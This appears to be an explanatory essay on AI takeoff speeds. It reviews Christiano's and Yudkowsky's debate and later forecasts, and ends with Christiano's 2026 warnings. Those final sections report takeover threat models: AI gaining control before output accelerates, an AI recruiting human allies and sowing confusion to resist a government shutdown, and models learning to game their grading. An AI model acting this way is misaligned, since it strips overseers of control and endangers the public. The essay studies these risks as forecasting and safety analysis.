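| triples | grows 3% | 0.97 | 2.19-fold | slow |
| quadruples | constant | 0.50 | 1.50-fold | fast |

If human output stays constant and AI output triples every year, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the year in which it doubles. This is much more gradual than the jump from 3% to 3,000% that Christiano was arguing against, yet both count as fast takeoffs. Failing the test for a slow takeoff would therefore be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's picture.

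Around 2023 Christiano raised his estimate for a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary, like the ones in the table. His probability for a truly abrupt leap had fallen below 10%. He thought AI output was more than tripling each year, which would produce a fast takeoff in this simple model if that continued.

Christiano expected several things to make the real economy take off more slowly than the model. People and AI are partly complementary: together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. For example, AI might handle short tasks while people manage long projects. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that this difference in task length would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. AI progress also depends on computers and large training runs, so doubling the supply of researchers doesn't double the pace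 of research. And investment in AI can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other factors favour a faster takeoff. AI companies might put half of their AI labour into improving AI, whereas only a tiny share of people do that work. Progress could then speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. The economic return on running more AI systems might also rise as they become more capable.

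Christiano thinks the biggest unknown is how much revenue AI will generate before the transformation. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counts as slow may depend on how accountants value AI research that hasn't yet produced anything to sell.

If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2031, takeoff would be slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period beginning no later than January 2027. Christiano thinks people find a slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly when they expect transformative AI in the 2020s. When he wrote this, he considered the 2030s most likely.

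### Losing control before output accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts search for precedents, thinks world output is the wrong thing to measure. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth speeds up only after companies deploy AI widely, which may take years. An AI trying to take control needs only to overcome its opposition, which may take much less time. People could therefore lose control while growth still looked normal.

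Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a historical precedent, though he warns against relying heavily on it. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850.

He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test is misleading. In one, AI advances steadily, profitable applications spread and the dangers become widely known, but slow deployment keeps growth near 3%. By the time companies have installed the older technology, much stronger AI is already driving growth of 300% a year. By the test, this takeoff counts as fast, although the world had plenty of warning.

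In the other, a government takes over the largest computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to defeat its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This takeoff counts as slow under the test, although the decisive event came with little warning. Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, including whether there have been warning incidents, how many groups have powerful AI and how aware people are of the risk.

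Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could use them to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. He also objected to the colonial precedent, and Kokotajlo took this seriously but didn't change his view much.

Kokotajlo's criticism is a strong argument against using world output as a warning signal. Even if growth usually accelerates before people lose control, it might do so only a few months before, and output statistics are published with a delay. The criticism is weaker against Christiano's economic forecast, which could be correct even if output is a poor measure of danger.

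### Replacing the word "slow"

Many of the takeoffs Christiano calls slow would be moderate on the scale in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Readers often understand "slow takeoff" in roughly Bostrom's sense, to mean that nothing dramatic will happen for decades.

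Raemon's *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* (2024) describes years of misunderstanding of the term on the forum LessWrong, and warns that policy-makers will make the same mistake. A smooth takeoff may finish earlier than a sharp one, because weaker AI helps to build stronger AI. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Commenters objected that a smooth takeoff can still be very short, and that any pair of words leaves out when takeoff starts, when it ends and how long it lasts.

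*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* explains that writers adopted the term "continuous" partly because "slow" could be a misnomer. But *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* points out that continuity doesn't make progress predictable. An S-shaped curve is continuous but hard to extrapolate before it bends, while a regular staircase is easy to extrapolate despite being discontinuous. The essay recommends "historical" and "ahistorical" instead, arguing that the real dispute is whether future AI progress will resemble past progress.

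In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson replaced the labels with a length of time. The clock starts when AI becomes good enough to take over 20% of cognitive tasks without much difficulty, and stops when the same is true of every cognitive task. Assuming AI reaches the second point by 2100, he gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

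Davidson's measure depends on what AI can do, so slow adoption distorts it less than it distorts world output. But the measure is harder to check, because people have to judge when AI has reached the 20% mark, and they may disagree by years.

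## The 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and how its forecasts stand

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on Discord in September 2021. Other researchers joined in, including Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. The participants began publishing the transcripts in November, and the argument continued in the comments. Both men expected AI to become able to improve itself far beyond human ability, which Yudkowsky calls "foom" when it happens very quickly. They disagreed about what would happen before then.

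### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano starts from the rate at which human researchers improve AI, say by doubling its usefulness every year. AI systems contribute little to this research at first, but eventually contribute as much as people do. He argues that AI will overtake the researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, because by the time it is much faster, it will already have overtaken them. Before an AI that could double its own ability in ten seconds, there would have been one that needed a month, and before that one that needed a year.

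He therefore expected doublings to take one year each until AI takes over the research, then six months, three months and so on, with all the later doublings adding up to one more year. This is still an explosion, but it begins at roughly the pace of the human research before it.

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours, but he doubted that it would have the lead of more than two years it would need to finish first. Christiano's rough guess was that the time an AI needs to foom halves each year. At that rate, going from two years to two hours would take 13 years, so the slower AI would finish long before the faster one existed.

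Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear pile, where raising the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above one turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, the speed of AI progress before crossing it would be a poor guide to the speed afterwards. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task falls.

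A commenter on the transcripts put the two ideas into one equation:

dx/dt = c + r·x

Here x is the quality of AI, c is the progress that human researchers make each year, and r is how strongly AI improves itself. At first c dominates and progress follows a straight line. When x reaches c/r, AI contributes as much as people do, so progress is twice as fast as it would be with people alone. Growth then becomes nearly exponential, without any jump in the curve. Christiano called this the right kind of model, though he expects the later phase to be hyperbolic.

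A pile with an outside source of neutrons behaves in a similar way, and human researchers are like that source. Below the threshold, a pile with multiplication factor k multiplies the source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The output gives plenty of warning if k rises slowly, but almost none if a single discovery takes k from 0.5 to 1.001. The analogy therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on how large individual steps in AI research are.

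Yudkowsky's example of a large step was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Christiano conceded that its successor AlphaZero was perhaps ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to how little effort had gone into Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem, and he expected such leaps to become rarer in fields that attract billions of dollars. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, was harder for him to explain. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, reported matching earlier translation systems with roughly 10 to 100 times less computing power. Christiano accepted this as evidence against his view and predicted that later gains would be smaller.

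### Chimps and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large steps is human evolution. He thinks chimps have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but far less than 10% of the effect humans have on the world. Natural selection added relatively few genes as it shaped our ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit each other, but the same kind of brain could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

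Christiano replied that evolution was not optimising for usefulness. He argued that features nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, whereas AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky objected that this gives a reason why AI might follow a smoother path but doesn't show that it will, and that evolution, the one known case, did not follow one.

They also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano thinks it was mostly size. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, he estimated that a chimp would be about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky pointed out that elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones. He argued that if size were enough, large animals should have become intelligent long ago, so human ancestors must have had better algorithms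 that made extra size worthwhile.

When Cotra pressed Yudkowsky, he said his view did not require a major new algorithm after the split from chimps, and that most of the improvements probably came earlier. This makes human evolution a weaker precedent for a single decisive insight. Yudkowsky can still use human evolution to make a worrying argument about scale, because developers can make a working AI 100 times larger by adding computers, which evolution could not do with brains.

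Christiano also denied that humans had taken over without warning. In his account, brains were growing quickly millions of years ago and culture was taking off hundreds of thousands of years ago. By 20,000 years ago the acceleration was clear, and an observer could have expected a complete transformation within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky considered this hindsight. He thought anyone reasoning like Christiano at the time would have dismissed handaxes as unimpressive next to a wasp's sting.

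The facts fit both accounts. Twenty thousand years is an instant on an evolutionary timescale but hundreds of generations for the people living through it. The precedent is frightening if AI research corresponds to evolution, but the change looks gradual if it corresponds to human culture.

### Regulation and world output

Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until AI kills everyone. He thinks rules and institutions hold the economy back more than a shortage of ideas does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but a company needs years to get permission to sell it. Laws that stop people from building houses will also stop AI from building them. On this view, only an AI powerful enough to bypass governments could transform the economy, and such an AI would have no reason to stop at producing an economic boom.

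Christiano answered that growth would start in other industries, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into data centres. He thought it unlikely that every government would block this, though some might. He expected hardware and software to make up 10% to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if computer production were 2.5% of the world economy and quadrupled with AI doing much of the work, he would see that as part of a foom.

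One commenter's objection depends less on regulation. Housing and healthcare already account for 30% to 35% of output, and people tend to spend more on them as they get richer. If AI makes everything else cheap, these sectors will take up a growing share of the economy and limit its growth. This is a serious problem for a forecast about world output but less of one for the crossover argument, since AI can speed up AI research without more housing or healthcare.

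### Forecasts about money and growth

The two men struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky considered the near future mostly unpredictable, and nobody could collect on his main forecast, that the world would end before growth took off. Most of the forecasts on record are therefore Christiano's.

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Growth hasn't reached that rate so far. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for that year and 3.1% for 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs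 of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

These figures fit Yudkowsky's forecast, and they also fit Christiano's because he set no date for the year of 10% growth. They don't show that regulation is the obstacle. Furman's US estimate is low partly because most of the money goes to imports, which add to other countries' output.

Christiano did better on the size of the AI industry. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and guessed that the total would reach trillions as takeoff approached. Yudkowsky expected bureaucracy to block most of the profits that would justify such spending, although he allowed for exceptions. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*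 (October 2026). Furman expects data-centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. Christiano had said that slow growth in the AI industry would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, so this growth counts in Christiano's favour.

Christiano's forecast for programming tools was much too low. He expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 would give $80 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, had reached revenue of $1 billion a year six months after its public release. This result favours Yudkowsky, who made no firm forecast but had said that if he were betting on a jump in revenue, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex.

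Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would underperform other companies exposed to AI as competition reduced its profit margins. Instead, in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, and by then its shares had risen far more than those of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he had offered as a comparison. Yudkowsky did not make an opposing forecast, and Christiano's error is only weak evidence about takeoff.

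### Mathematics

The clearest bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in his 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

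Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is modest evidence for his view, doubling the odds in his favour. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than smooth scaling. He had also warned that few people had invested in theorem proving, so a leap there would be weak evidence about fields where many people work.

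Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution, which is that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. Both models failed on the sixth, so the contest did not contradict Christiano's separate forecast of a less than 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem.

He was more clearly wrong about reasoning in general. In the late 2021 comments he predicted steady improvement in theorem proving and similar tasks, but expected only "crappy versions" and nothing at human level for five years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous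 problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed the Riemann Hypothesis in their debate. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end came within about five years and 65% if it took longer, and he doubted that fast growth would come first. The proof favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but by a factor of two at most, and Christiano said soon after giving his odds that such a proof would not surprise him much. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude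 pulled ahead near the end, so the proof was not fully automated.

Both men expected AI to pass through the range of human ability faster than it had in chess, where the climb from strong amateur to champion took decades. Yudkowsky predicted that these climbs would keep getting shorter, and Christiano predicted that they would take years rather than decades. AI went from its first Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, which supports both predictions.

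### AI doing AI research

In late 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that adding more layers to language models had basically stopped improving their real quality at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He thought further progress would need at least one major new idea. Christiano expected a smooth rise to human level, mostly from larger models and small improvements. GPT-4, released in 2023, was far more capable than GPT-3, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess. It is less clear who was right about the need for new ideas. Developers have since added extensive training in step-by-step reasoning, and the two might disagree about whether that is a major change.

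METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. This steady growth looks like what Christiano described, although it is faster than the yearly doublings he assumed. Doubling the task length also need not double the pace of research.

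Anthropic has published a more direct measure of the crossover. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. The ratio of Claude-led to human-led work rose from about 1:100 to about 1:3, which is at least five doublings in six months. Christiano had expected AI's output to take about a year to double at this stage.

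The comparison exaggerates the speed. Once a model is reliable enough to lead a project, the share of work it leads can rise quickly even if research speeds up only a little. By Anthropic's figures, people still led most of the work in August, so the crossover had not yet happened there.

The order of events supports Christiano, since AI that is moderately good at research has arrived before any foom. The effect on the wider economy supports him less well. In 2021 he said that a giant project in which a company like Google automated itself, without large economic effects elsewhere, would be evidence for Yudkowsky. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), and world growth remained ordinary. This only partly matches the scenario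 he described, because AI companies are already selling a great deal to everyone else.

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in 2026 and gave that year's Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wants to stop them is as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military.

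He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In the second lecture, he described how an AI might recruit human allies and spread confusion about who was responsible if a government tried to shut it down (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

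He gave more precise figures in an interview a few days later. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises his estimate as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%. The takeover figure is lower because an AI able to seize power might not try, or might fail. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports an estimate near 50% for a takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

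His timelines have shortened dramatically. When he recorded the Olympiad bet in 2022, he gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

His view of takeoff has changed less. He still describes an intelligence explosion that lasts long enough for people to act during it, and two of his positions would make little sense if it were over in hours. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models, because China might otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through the explosion. He also hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while the explosion is under way.

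The expectation that the economy will provide years of warning has weakened. In 2021 Christiano called an explosion confined to software, with no earlier effect on the physical economy, coherent but unlikely. In 2026 he argued that humans might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He also gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, although world economic growth was still about 3%.

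Takeoff could still count as slow under his 2018 definition, but only if superintelligence took some time to transform the economy. Suppose growth stays at 3% through 2027 and the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030. Output would then have to grow by about 37% in each of 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years from 2026 through 2029.
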